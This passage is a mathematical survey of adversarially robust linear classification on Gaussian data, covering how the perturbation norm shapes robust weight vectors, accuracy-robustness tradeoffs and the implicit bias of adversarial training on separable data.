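| 0 | (1, 10) | 78.6° | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| 0.05 | (1, 5.14) | 73.3° | 91.1% | 86.7% | 85.5% | 83.1% |
| 0.1 | (1, 1.60) | 52.3° | 87.4% | 83.1% | 75.9% | 81.8% |
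| 0.2 | (1, 0.54) | 22.8° | 85.4% | 79.5% | 49.7% | 79.1% |

At a budget of 0.2, the Fisher direction does slightly worse than guessing, while the mean-difference direction is within half a percentage point of the best possible result.

The best direction at ε = 0.1 still uses the second coordinate, even though the adversary could cancel that coordinate's entire mean. Dropping the coordinate would reduce robust accuracy from 83.1% to 81.6%. An ℓ2 adversary has to split its budget between the two coordinates, whereas an ℓ∞ adversary can perturb each by the full ε. The ℓ2 adversary's best attack on a classifier that uses both coordinates therefore leaves part of the second coordinate's signal intact.

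The standard and robust directions are the same only when the Fisher direction points along μ. Otherwise, adding c changes the weights by different factors, and any positive ℓ2 budget below ‖μ‖ changes the direction. Bhagoji and colleagues describe a more general condition, in which one classifier is optimal for every budget if the adversary's norm has the same shape as the noise. When the shapes differ, the best classifier depends on the budget, and gaining robustness means giving up some accuracy.

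Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, studied data with equal variance in all directions. They found no conflict between standard and robust accuracy for two equally common classes under ℓ2 changes. If one class is more common, however, no classifier achieves the best of both. The direction is still μ, but the bias has to change because the attack brings the classes closer together and the boundary must move further towards the rarer one.

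### Does adversarial training find this direction?

So far, w has maximised robust accuracy, whereas adversarial training minimises a loss. With unlimited Gaussian data, the two give the same direction for the logistic loss. The average loss depends on w only through the mean and variance of y·(w·x) after the attack, which are w·μ − ε‖w‖ and wᵀΣw. It falls as the mean rises and grows with the variance, because the logistic loss is convex. At a nonzero optimum, these effects balance:

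μ − εw/‖w‖ = ρΣw, for some positive number ρ

Maximising robust accuracy leads to an equation of the same form, possibly with a different ρ. Multiplying w by ρ removes ρ and leaves μ = Σw + εw/‖w‖, which has only one solution. Both methods therefore give the direction of (Σ + cI)⁻¹μ, with the same c. Dobriban and colleagues identify broader conditions under which minimising a convex loss also maximises robust accuracy.

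### The Gaussian likelihood model

Ilyas and colleagues used a different objective for the same two classes. Their learner estimates a mean μ and a covariance Σ instead of choosing w directly. It does this by maximum likelihood, which finds the Gaussian model under which the observed inputs are most probable. It then classifies an input x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Without an adversary and with unlimited data, it recovers the true parameters, and hence the Fisher direction.

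The adversary in this model makes each input as improbable as possible under the Gaussian of its own class. An input becomes less probable as its Mahalanobis distance from the class mean grows, and this distance is measured in each direction relative to the standard deviation in that direction. In the example, a step of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation along the first coordinate and a whole standard deviation along the second, but both steps use the same amount of the adversary's budget. Ilyas and colleagues attribute vulnerability to this mismatch between the Mahalanobis distance and the distance used to set the budget.

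Their first theorem gives the mismatch a formula. It replaces the fixed budget with a penalty on the size of the change, with strength C. The theorem prints the penalty as a multiple of ‖δ‖, but the proof uses the squared length. At the true parameters, and leaving out constant factors, the attack raises the loss by

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and d is the number of coordinates. If the coordinates vary independently, each one adds (Cσᵢ²/(Cσᵢ² − 1))² − 1, which becomes very large as σᵢ² falls towards 1/C. For a fixed total variance, the total increase is smallest when all variances are equal. With C = 200, variances of 1 and 0.01 give an increase of 3.01, almost all from the second coordinate. Two variances of 0.505, which have the same total, give an increase of 0.04.

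The second theorem describes what the learner estimates when it trains against the adversary. The estimated mean is still μ, but for small enough budgets the estimated covariance becomes

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. To derive this for one coordinate, let v be the true variance and s the learner's estimate. The best attack pushes each input further from its class mean and multiplies its distance from the mean by λs/(λs − 1). The variance of the attacked inputs is then v(λs/(λs − 1))². The learner's best estimate equals this variance, so s = v(λs/(λs − 1))². This is a quadratic equation in s, and its larger solution is

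s = v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

The amount added to a variance ranges from 1/λ when the variance is near zero to 2/λ when it is very large. The robust covariance is therefore close to the ridge form, which adds the same constant c to every variance. With 1/λ = 0.1, the variances in the example rise from 1 and 0.01 to 1.19 and 0.137. The classifier's direction changes from (1, 10) to (1, 0.87), and its angle with μ falls from 78.6° to 35.3°.

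For small budgets, 1/λ grows in proportion to ε. The theorem's printed bounds imply growth proportional to √ε, because part of the proof has ε where the constraint requires ε².

### What the alignment theorem compares

The third theorem concerns the alignment between the input gradient and μ. It uses the condition number κ of the covariance, which is the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest. For a classifier with direction Σ⁻¹μ, the lowest alignment that any μ can produce is

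2√κ / (1 + κ)

The worst alignment falls as the condition number κ rises. Σᵣ has a smaller condition number than Σ, so the robust classifier's worst alignment is better than the standard classifier's. In the example, κ falls from 100 to 8.7, which raises the worst alignment from 0.198 to 0.608 and reduces the largest possible angle from 78.6° to 52.5°.

The mean μ = (1, 0.1) is a worst case for the standard classifier because each coordinate's mean is proportional to its standard deviation. The robust classifier's worst case, where its angle is largest, is at about μ = (1, 0.34). The theorem compares these two worst cases, so it does not show that alignment improves for any particular μ.

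Two other features of the model limit how far the theorem applies to adversarial training. The first is the budget, which fixes only the average squared size of the changes, so individual inputs can receive larger or smaller ones. Ilyas and colleagues analyse changes that are a linear function of an input's displacement from its class mean. For these changes, the average budget approximates a limit on each input. The approximation becomes exact in high dimension if many directions contribute, because the sizes of the changes then concentrate around a single value. The example has only two coordinates, and the second accounts for about 90% of the average squared size.

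The objective also differs from accuracy, because an adversary that makes an input improbable pushes it away from its own class mean, which can move it away from the decision boundary and make it easier to classify. With 1/λ = 0.1, the root-mean-square size of the changes is 0.285. Against an adversary with a strict ℓ2 budget of this size, the most accurate direction is (1, 0.36), at an angle of about 14° with μ instead of 35.3°. Robust accuracy differs only slightly, at 76.8% against 76.0%.

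### Does alignment improve for every mean?

For a fixed μ, the alignment of the Fisher direction has a simple formula. Choose coordinates along which the noise is independent, and let aᵢ = 1/σᵢ² be the inverse variances. The weights are then aᵢμᵢ, and the alignment with μ is

Σ aᵢμᵢ² / √(Σ aᵢ²μᵢ² · Σ μᵢ²) = 1/√(1 + CV²)

where Σ here stands for a sum over the coordinates. CV is the coefficient of variation of the inverse variances (their standard deviation divided by their mean), with each one weighted by μᵢ². Only relative differences between the variances matter, and only in directions where the classes differ.

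In the example, the inverse variances are 1 and 100, weighted 100 to 1. Their weighted coefficient of variation (CV) is 4.95, which gives the alignment of 0.198. Replacing Σ with Σᵣ reduces the CV to 0.71 and raises the alignment to 0.816.

The same formula settles the question for the ridge form. Write bᵢ = 1/(σᵢ² + c), and let E denote an average weighted by μᵢ². The squared alignment is then E[b]²/E[b²]. Raising c lowers each bᵢ at the rate bᵢ², so the logarithm of the squared alignment changes at the rate

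2·(E[b³]/E[b²] − E[b²]/E[b])

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[b²]² is at most E[b]·E[b³], so this rate is never negative. It is zero only when all the coordinates with a nonzero mean have the same variance, in which case the alignment is already 1. In every other case, a larger ℓ2 budget brings the best direction under the ridge form closer to μ.

The covariance in the likelihood model has the same effect. It raises small variances by a larger factor than large ones, without changing their order. This reduces the relative spread of the inverse variances for any weights, so the improvement that Ilyas and colleagues prove for the worst case holds for every mean.

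A direction that is less aligned with μ can be more robust. At a budget of 0.1, the mean-difference direction has an alignment of 1 and a robust accuracy of 81.8%, while the best direction has an alignment of 0.61 and a robust accuracy of 83.1%.

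## How does the perturbation norm change the robust direction?

A larger perturbation budget never turns the best weight vector away from the mean-difference direction, μ, under the ℓ2 norm, but it can under other norms. The best weight vectors against two adversaries can be almost perpendicular for the same data. To separate the effect of the norm from that of the covariance, we assume for now that the noise has variance 1 in every direction, which makes μ the Fisher direction.

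### Equal noise and ℓ2 changes

If the ℓ2 budget is smaller than the length of μ, the allowed shift that brings the class mean closest to zero points straight along μ. The projection formula w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z\*) then gives

w = (1 − ε/‖μ‖)·μ

This is a shorter vector in the same direction. When the classes are equally common, the attack lowers the best possible accuracy from Φ(‖μ‖) to Φ(‖μ‖ − ε), and the same classifier is optimal with and without the attack.

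If class +1 makes up a share π of the inputs, the best classifier under attack predicts +1 when

(1 − ε/‖μ‖)·μ·x > ½·log((1 − π)/π)

Dobriban and colleagues proved this. In their example, ‖μ‖ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, so the attack halves the effective separation of the classes, which doubles the threshold on μ·x from 0.69 to 1.39.

| Rule | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict +1 above 0.69 | 88.8% | 79.2% |
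| Predict +1 above 1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% |
| Always predict −1 | 80% | 80% |

Under attack, the best standard classifier does worse than a rule that ignores the input.

The proof shows that for any classifier, there is a linear classifier with direction μ that is at least as good on both measures. It uses the fact that, among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when extended by ε in every direction.

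1. For each class, take the region where the classifier gets that class wrong. Replace it with a half-space of the same probability, bounded by a plane perpendicular to μ. Standard errors stay the same, and robust errors cannot rise.
2. The two half-spaces together cover the whole space. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which says that such half-spaces are the most powerful way to tell two Gaussians apart.
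3. Where the half-spaces overlap, shrink them until they share a single boundary. Both kinds of error can only fall, and the result is a linear classifier.

### Soft-thresholding under ℓ∞ changes

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the allowed changes form a cube. To find the point of the cube nearest to μ, limit each entry of μ to the range from −ε to ε. Subtracting this point from μ gives the robust weights:

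- wᵢ = μᵢ − ε if μᵢ is above ε
- wᵢ = 0 if μᵢ is between −ε and ε
- wᵢ = μᵢ + ε if μᵢ is below −ε

This operation, called soft-thresholding, shrinks the magnitude of every entry by ε and sets entries with magnitude below ε to zero. The resulting classifier has robust accuracy Φ(‖w‖₂). Dobriban and colleagues proved that no other linear classifier does better, whatever the class proportions. When the classes are equally common, no nonlinear classifier does better either, by the argument behind the projection formula.

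Adversarial training finds the soft-thresholded direction when data are unlimited and the classes are equally common. For a given ℓ2 length of w, the spread of the score y·(w·x) doesn't depend on the direction of w, and the attack lowers the score's mean to w·μ − ε‖w‖₁. Any loss that falls as the score rises is therefore smallest where this mean is largest, and the soft-thresholded direction maximises this mean at every length.

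If the coordinates are independent but have different variances, the nearest point of the cube is the same, and each thresholded entry is divided by that coordinate's variance. A feature therefore gets nonzero weight only if its mean exceeds ε, however small its variance. By contrast, the ridge form for ℓ2 perturbations gives some weight to every independent feature with a nonzero mean.

With equal variances, soft-thresholding leaves the direction unchanged only if all the nonzero entries of μ have the same absolute value. Otherwise, it shrinks small entries by a larger proportion than large ones, so w no longer points in the same direction as μ.

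### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Suppose one feature has mean 1 and a hundred others have mean 0.1, all with variance 1. The squared length of μ is 1 + 100·0.01 = 2, so the standard accuracy of the mean-difference direction is Φ(√2) = 92.1%. The ℓ1 norm of μ is 11, so an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.1 lowers the mean score by 1.1, from 2 to 0.9, which leaves a robust accuracy of 73.8%.

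Soft-thresholding with ε = 0.1 reduces the first weight to 0.9 and the others to zero, so the robust classifier uses only the first feature. Its direction is at 45° to μ, which lowers its alignment with the mean difference to 0.71, from 1 under standard training. Its standard accuracy is 84.1% and its robust accuracy is 81.6%.

These four accuracies also hold for the two-coordinate example from the previous section, with means 1 and 0.1 and variances 1 and 0.01, if the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The average of the hundred weak features has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01, and the adversary can move it by 0.1, so it behaves like the second coordinate. Robust training discards both. This reduces the angle between the weight vector and μ from 78.6° to 5.7° in the two-coordinate example, but increases it from 0° to 45° here. As robustness improves, alignment with the mean difference can therefore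 rise or fall, depending on how the same information is divided among the inputs.

An ℓ1 adversary has the opposite effect on the weights. Its best shift lowers the largest entries of μ to a common cap, chosen so that the total reduction equals ε. The robust weights are the entries of μ after this capping. With ε = 0.9, the first entry falls from 1 to 0.1, so all 101 features get the same weight. The next table compares the three classifiers under each kind of attack.

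| Weights | No attack | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | ℓ1, ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, μ | 92.1% | 82.0% | 73.8% | 78.2% |
| First feature only | 84.1% | 69.1% | 81.6% | 54.0% |
| All features equally | 86.3% | 72.4% | 53.6% | 84.3% |

Each classifier is the best possible against one of the adversaries and clearly worse against the other two. The weight vectors for the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 adversaries are 84° apart. An ℓ∞ adversary makes small changes to many features, so relying on a few strong features is safer. An ℓ1 adversary does the most damage by concentrating its budget on one heavily weighted feature, so spreading the weight is safer.

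With more than two classes, the robust direction can also depend on how common each class is. Dobriban and colleagues added a third class with mean zero, halfway between the other two, and considered classifiers that separate the classes with two parallel planes. If the middle class is rare, the best robust classifier never predicts it and soft-thresholds μ by ε. If the middle class is common enough to be worth predicting, the threshold becomes 2ε, because neighbouring classes are only half as far apart. In the example with a budget of 0.05, the weak features keep some weight when the middle class is rare but lose all of it when the threshold doubles.

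### A limit on every accurate classifier

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) uses a similar mixture of strong and weak features to show that high standard accuracy can rule out robustness. The first feature equals the label y with probability p ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise. The other d features are independent Gaussians with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

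Averaging the weak features gives a very accurate classifier if d is large. For d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average is correct 99.9% of the time, whereas the first feature is correct only with probability p = 0.95. But an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot alter its sign.

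The theorem covers all classifiers, linear or not. If a classifier's error rate on unperturbed inputs is at most r, then for any budget of at least 2η,

robust accuracy ≤ r·p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the first feature reaches it.

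The proof uses an adversary that leaves the first feature unchanged and shifts each weak feature by −2ηy, which gives the weak features the same distribution as those of the other class.

1. Sometimes the first feature and the weak features indicate the same class. Let u be the probability that the classifier then predicts the opposite class.
2. Sometimes they indicate different classes. Let v be the probability that the classifier then follows the first feature.
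3. Without an attack, the weak features come from the correct class. The first feature agrees with them with probability p, and the classifier is wrong with probability u. Otherwise it is wrong with probability v. The standard error is therefore pu + (1 − p)v.
4. Under attack, the weak features indicate the wrong class. With probability p the first feature is right, and the classifier is correct only if it follows that feature. Otherwise everything indicates the wrong class, and the classifier is correct only if it predicts the opposite. Its accuracy is pv + (1 − p)u.
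5. Multiplying the standard error by p/(1 − p) gives pv + p²u/(1 − p). Since p is at least one half, this is no smaller than the accuracy under attack, which proves the bound.

Any behaviour that helps on unperturbed inputs therefore hurts on attacked ones, and more data would not change this. The conflict comes from the data distribution, on which no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that people may be both accurate and robust on real images, but argue that a model could still rely on fragile features in those images and lose accuracy when trained not to.

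Their second theorem covers a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, for η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975. Standard training gives a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1% against a budget of 2η. Adversarial training puts all the weight on the first feature, and both accuracies equal p for any budget between 2η and 1. Soft-thresholding also gives the weak features zero weight, since their means are all below ε. In the example with d = 10,000, the robust direction is 73° from the mean difference, because the weak features account for most of the mean-difference vector's length.

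### Sparse weights and attributions

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same cut-off in a linear classifier of handwritten 5s and 7s, trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. The soft-thresholding formula does not strictly apply because neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent, but the pattern of weights matches it.

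They then trained a classifier in the standard way on only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few enough pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained classifier. In this task, choosing the right features was enough for robustness without adversarial examples. Adding weaker pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, explain the sparsity through individual training steps, without assuming Gaussian data. When training uses an example under an ℓ∞ attack, the weight wᵢ changes in proportion to

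y·xᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ)

The first term moves the weight in the direction that the feature supports, and its average measures the feature's strength. The second pulls the weight towards zero with a force of ε, whatever the feature's strength, so the weight tends to shrink if the feature is weaker than ε. Chalasani and colleagues proved a version of this for groups of features that are independent of the rest once the label is known. They showed that, on average, the weights of weak features shrink at a rate proportional to how much ε exceeds the group's strength.

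Their main interest was attribution, which divides a model's output among its input features to explain a prediction. One common method, integrated gradients, averages the input gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. In a linear model, a feature with zero weight therefore gets zero attribution.

Chalasani and colleagues tested logistic regression on two tabular datasets and convolutional networks on images of digits and clothing. In every case, they found an ℓ∞ budget that made the attributions sparser with little or no loss of standard accuracy. An ℓ1 penalty worked almost as well as adversarial training for logistic regression, but for the convolutional networks it gave much less sparse attributions at the same accuracy. They concluded that sparse attributions in deep networks need not come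 from sparse weights. The linear explanation therefore correctly predicts the effect on networks but may not identify its cause.

### Changing a few entries without limit

A classifier that relies on a few features is vulnerable to an ℓ0 adversary, which may change up to k entries of the input by any amount. The ℓ0 "norm" counts nonzero entries and is not a true norm, so the dual-norm formulas don't apply. If a linear classifier has even one nonzero weight, the adversary can move the score arbitrarily far in either direction by changing the corresponding input entry, and can therefore reverse every prediction.

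*Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) gives the robust error of a linear classifier as one half, which is the error of a constant prediction when the classes are equally common. But by the paper's own definition, a linear classifier with a nonzero weight has an error of 100%. In images, the limited range of pixel values prevents arbitrarily large changes, but a few pixels can still be enough to fool a classifier, as in the earlier experiment where changing a handful reduced an adversarially trained digit classifier to chance.

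Delgosha and colleagues therefore propose a two-step nonlinear rule. It first discards coordinates that would hurt classification more than help it under attack. It then multiplies each remaining coordinate by its weight, removes the k largest and k smallest products, and sums the rest.

Suppose five entries with equal weights contribute 2, 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, for a total of 6. If an adversary changes one entry's contribution from 1 to −1000, the ordinary sum becomes −995. With k = 1, the rule removes the largest and smallest contributions, 2 and −1000, and gets 3, which is still positive, so the prediction stays the same.

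The truncated sum after an attack differs from the ordinary sum before it by at most 8k times the largest original product, so the rule works best when no single entry contributes much to the sum. If the signal is spread evenly over d independent coordinates, Delgosha and colleagues' bound implies that the attack's effect vanishes as d grows, provided k grows more slowly than √(d/log d). For independent coordinates in general, they proved that the rule's error approaches the lowest possible error as d grows.

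### Training with a budget that is too large

If an ℓ∞ budget exceeds every entry of μ, soft-thresholding sets all the weights to zero, and no classifier can do better than chance under attack. But training with such a budget can produce a classifier with near-optimal standard accuracy. Hayes (2020) trained a linear classifier on a single feature with mean 1 and variance 1 in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*. Its standard accuracy was 84.12% after training with no adversary and 84.06% after training with a budget of 20. The best possible standard accuracy is 84.13%.

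Hayes explains this with the loss −y·f(x), for which the average training step is easy to follow. When the weight is positive, the adversary pushes the classes past each other, and the weight falls in proportion to ε − μ. When the weight is negative, the adversary pushes the classes further apart, and the weight rises in proportion to ε + μ. The weight therefore oscillates around zero, but because it rises faster than it falls, it is positive more often than negative. With μ = 1 and ε = 1.5, it is positive in five steps out of six.

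In the long run, the weight is positive in a share (1 + μ/ε)/2 of steps, which is 52.5% at a budget of ε = 20. A one-feature classifier with no bias has an accuracy of about 84% if its weight is positive and 16% if it is negative. The result at ε = 20 therefore depends on when training stops, and it is weak evidence of how reliably such training works. Hayes notes that the chance of ending with an accurate classifier falls as the budget grows.

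With many features, a linear classifier can be accurate even when its weights are not optimal. Hayes states that any positive weights are optimal in any number of dimensions, but this is exactly true only for one feature. When the features have equal means and variances, the optimal weights are all equal. But with 100 features of mean 1 and variance 1, weights of equal magnitude give an accuracy of 97.7% even if 40 of them have the wrong sign.

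Hayes found no such tolerance in nonlinear classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and advises caution in applying results from Gaussian models to real images. The finding for linear classifiers concerns only standard accuracy at budgets large enough to effectively reverse the training labels, so it does not contradict the theorems on robust accuracy. But it shows that a linear classifier can recover from an attack during training merely because the data are symmetric and only the sign of its score matters.

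## What happens when the training data can be separated without error?

With unlimited data from two overlapping Gaussian classes, every linear classifier makes some errors, and minimising the loss determines the direction of w. But a finite training set is often linearly separable, meaning that some w classifies every example correctly. This is true whatever the labels if the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as examples. When the data are separable, the loss alone no longer determines the direction of w.

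### A loss without a minimum

The bias is zero throughout this section. Suppose w separates the training data, so that y·(w·x) is positive for every example. Lengthening w then lowers the logistic loss of every example. The average loss approaches zero as w grows, but no finite w makes it zero.

Each step of gradient descent adds positive multiples of the vectors y·x to w. If u is any separating vector, u·(y·x) is positive for every example, so each step increases u·w. The gradient is therefore never zero, and the weights grow without limit.

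Every separating direction brings the loss to zero in this way, so the training algorithm determines which one w approaches. Researchers call this tendency the algorithm's implicit bias.

For gradient descent with small enough steps, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ·log t + remainder

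The vector ŵ has the smallest ℓ2 norm of all vectors w for which the score y·(w·x) is at least 1 on every training example. It points in the ℓ2 maximum-margin direction, because the shortest vector that meets this constraint also has the largest ratio of smallest score to length. The remainder stays bounded for almost every data set, so w turns towards ŵ from any starting point.

When an example's score y·f(x) is large, its logistic loss is close to exp(−y·f(x)), so an example with a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as one with a score of 20. As w grows, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary, known as support vectors. In the limit, w is a positive combination of only these examples, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin classifier.

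### Adding an adversary

An adversary with budget ε lowers every score by ε‖w‖∗. Let γ be the largest margin that any linear classifier achieves on the training set, measured in the adversary's norm. If ε is below γ, some linear classifier still classifies every attacked example correctly, so no finite weights minimize the adversarial loss either.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, found the direction that gradient descent approaches in this case. They used the exponential loss, exp(−y·f(x)), which has the same tail as the logistic loss. Among vectors of ℓ2 length 1, the limit is the one that maximises

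(smallest y·(w·x) over the training set) − ε‖w‖∗

For ℓ2 changes, the second term is ε for every unit vector, so it doesn't affect the choice of vector. Standard and adversarial training therefore approach the same direction, whereas for overlapping Gaussian classes they usually approach different directions.

For other norms, ‖w‖∗ varies among vectors of ℓ2 length 1, so the limiting direction can change. Li and colleagues showed that this direction also minimises ‖w‖₂ + η‖w‖∗ among vectors that give every example a score of at least 1, where η depends on the budget ε. They call it a maximum mixed-norm margin direction. As ε approaches γ, this direction approaches the maximum-margin direction in the adversary's norm.

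A training set with a single example is enough to show the effect. Let y·x = (2, 1), and start gradient descent from zero:

- Without an adversary, every step adds a multiple of (2, 1), so w points along (2, 1).
- With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the adversary lowers both entries by 0.5 while both weights are positive. Later steps add multiples of (1.5, 0.5), and w turns towards that direction.
- With a budget of 1, the attacked example is (1, 0), and w turns towards (1, 0).
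- With a budget of 1.5, the attacked example is (0.5, −0.5) while both weights are positive, so the second weight falls. Once it is negative, the adversary raises the second entry instead, and the weight rises again. It hovers around zero while the first weight keeps growing, so w again turns towards (1, 0).

The limiting directions are soft-thresholded versions of (2, 1), just as adversarial training soft-thresholds the mean when the classes are Gaussian with equal noise. The limit is (1, 0) for every budget from 1 up to the maximum ℓ∞ margin, which is 2. Standard training's direction, (2, 1), has an ℓ∞ margin of only 1.67, so an attack with a budget between 1.67 and 2 can make that classifier misclassify training points, but not the classifier with direction (1, 0).

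If the attack budget ε is larger than the margin γ, every nonzero weight vector misclassifies at least one attacked example, and scaling the vector up eventually raises the loss. Li and colleagues proved that the adversarial loss then has a single finite minimiser. The same vector minimises the standard loss plus λ‖w‖∗, for some λ that depends on ε and the data.

For instance, if there is one feature and two examples have y·x equal to 1 and 3, then γ = 1. With a budget of 1.5, the average exponential loss under attack is smallest at w = ½·log 3 ≈ 0.55. Standard training with a penalty of 0.58·|w| gives the same weight. In the example with y·x = (2, 1), any ℓ∞ budget above 2 makes w = 0 optimal.

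### How long the limit takes

Soudry and colleagues also found that after T steps of standard training, the loss is about 1/T. The distance between the normalised weight vector and its limit, the maximum-margin direction, shrinks much more slowly, as 1/log T for almost every data set. Going from a thousand steps to a million halves this distance, and halving it again takes a trillion steps in total.

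Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks approaches the maximum-margin direction much faster than standard training when the support vectors span the input space. One minus the alignment with that direction shrinks at a rate of 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/log² T for standard training on almost every data set.

The rate is faster because adversarial training makes w longer. The part of w perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction stays bounded, so the angle between w and that direction shrinks as w grows. The loss falls to about 1/T when the smallest score reaches about log T. Each unit of length along the maximum-margin direction adds γ to that score without an adversary, but only γ − ε under attack. To reach the same loss, adversarial training therefore needs a w of length about log T/(γ − ε) rather than log T/γ.

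With a fixed budget, this changes the speed only by a constant factor. At ε = 0.95γ, w is about 20 times as long as in standard training, but its length still grows as log T. Li and colleagues get the 1/√T rate by choosing the budget according to the number of steps, with γ − ε close to √(log T/T), which requires knowing the maximum margin in advance. For norms other than ℓ2, the rate they prove is again logarithmic.

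Two classifiers with the same limit can therefore still differ after any practical amount of training. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, by Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), gives an extreme case with one training example, y·x = (1, 0), and starting weights (0, c). The best direction is (1, 0), with an ℓ2 margin of 1. Standard training never changes the second weight, because the second entry of the input is zero, and the first weight grows only as log t. For a margin of α, the first weight must reach cα/√(1 − α²), which takes about exp(cα/√(1 − α²)) steps. The published theorem gives exp(c/(1 − α)), which is too large, but the number of steps is exponential either way.

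With c = 10 and a step size of 1, standard training needs more than 900 million steps to reach a margin of 0.9. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.9 needs 13 steps, because the term ε‖w‖ directly reduces the second weight. These counts come from a deliberately bad starting point. If the weights start at zero, they point in the best direction after one step of standard training.

Charles and colleagues proved that adversarial training by gradient descent from zero reaches a margin equal to the budget ε in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with 1/(γ − ε). The idea is easiest to see in the perceptron, an older algorithm that changes w only when it gets an example wrong. In the adversarial version, each update adds an attacked example, y·x − εw/‖w‖, to w. Suppose no input is longer than 1, and let u be the unit vector in the maximum-margin direction.

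1. Each update increases w·u by at least γ − ε, so after T updates w·u is at least T(γ − ε).
2. Each update happens when the attacked score is zero or negative, so it increases the squared length of w by at most (1 + ε)². After T updates, w is no longer than √T·(1 + ε).
3. Since w·u cannot exceed the length of w, T is at most ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))².

When the updates stop, every training example has a margin of at least ε. For γ = 1 and ε = 0.9, this takes at most 361 updates.

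Training on attacked examples doesn't by itself guarantee that the margin grows quickly. Charles and colleagues also considered a learner that keeps all the attacked examples from earlier rounds and, in each round, picks an arbitrary classifier that correctly separates the classes in both these examples and the original data. In the worst case, the number of rounds in which the classifier has a small margin grows exponentially with the number of input entries d. This can happen because a high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are far apart, and the attacked examples from one bad classifier may not rule out the next. The result assumes the worst possible choice of classifier in each round, which few practical algorithms would make.

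In experiments on two synthetic clusters and on two separable species from the Iris flower data, adversarial gradient descent quickly reached a margin equal to its budget and then slowed down. Standard training took much longer to reach the same margins. Adversarial training also lowered the standard loss faster, although it minimises a different loss.

The direction of w can therefore still be changing when the training loss is tiny. Validation loss can also rise while the classifier improves. If the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies a validation example, the loss on that example keeps growing as w gets longer, even while the direction of w improves. Soudry and colleagues saw this in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in 2017. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

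### The optimiser's part in choosing the norm

The ℓ2 norm appears in these limits because gradient descent is steepest descent in that norm. Other algorithms lead to margins in other norms, even without an adversary. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, while sign gradient descent changes all the weights by the same amount.

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses earlier results on these algorithms to show that each one approaches the linear classifier that is most robust on the training set to a particular type of attack. Coordinate descent approaches the most robust classifier for ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent for ℓ2 attacks and sign gradient descent for ℓ1 attacks. The table shows the limits for the example with y·x = (2, 1).

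| Training | Limiting direction | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no adversary | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Gradient descent, ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.21 | 1.75 | 2.33 |
| Gradient descent, ℓ∞ budget from 1 up to 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coordinate descent, no adversary | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sign gradient descent, no adversary | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 1.5 | 3 |

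Coordinate descent finds the direction most robust to ℓ∞ attacks without training on attacked examples. A very weak ℓ1 penalty has the same effect, and neither method requires an attack budget. In simulations by Faghri and colleagues, adversarial training found the most robust classifier only when they gave it the largest budget that the data allowed. The robustness guarantee covers the training points but not accuracy on new inputs.

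The effects of the optimiser and the adversary combine. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, extended the result of Li and colleagues to any algorithm that measures its steps in an ℓr norm. In the limit of very small steps, adversarial training approaches the direction that minimises

‖w‖ᵣ + λ‖w‖∗

among vectors that give every training example a score of at least 1. The first norm comes from the optimiser and the second from the adversary, and λ grows with the budget. At the largest budget for which the attacked data remain separable, the optimiser no longer matters. In the example, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 still leaves coordinate descent at (1, 0) and sign gradient descent at (1, 1), but for budgets between 1 and 2 all three algorithms approach (1, 0).

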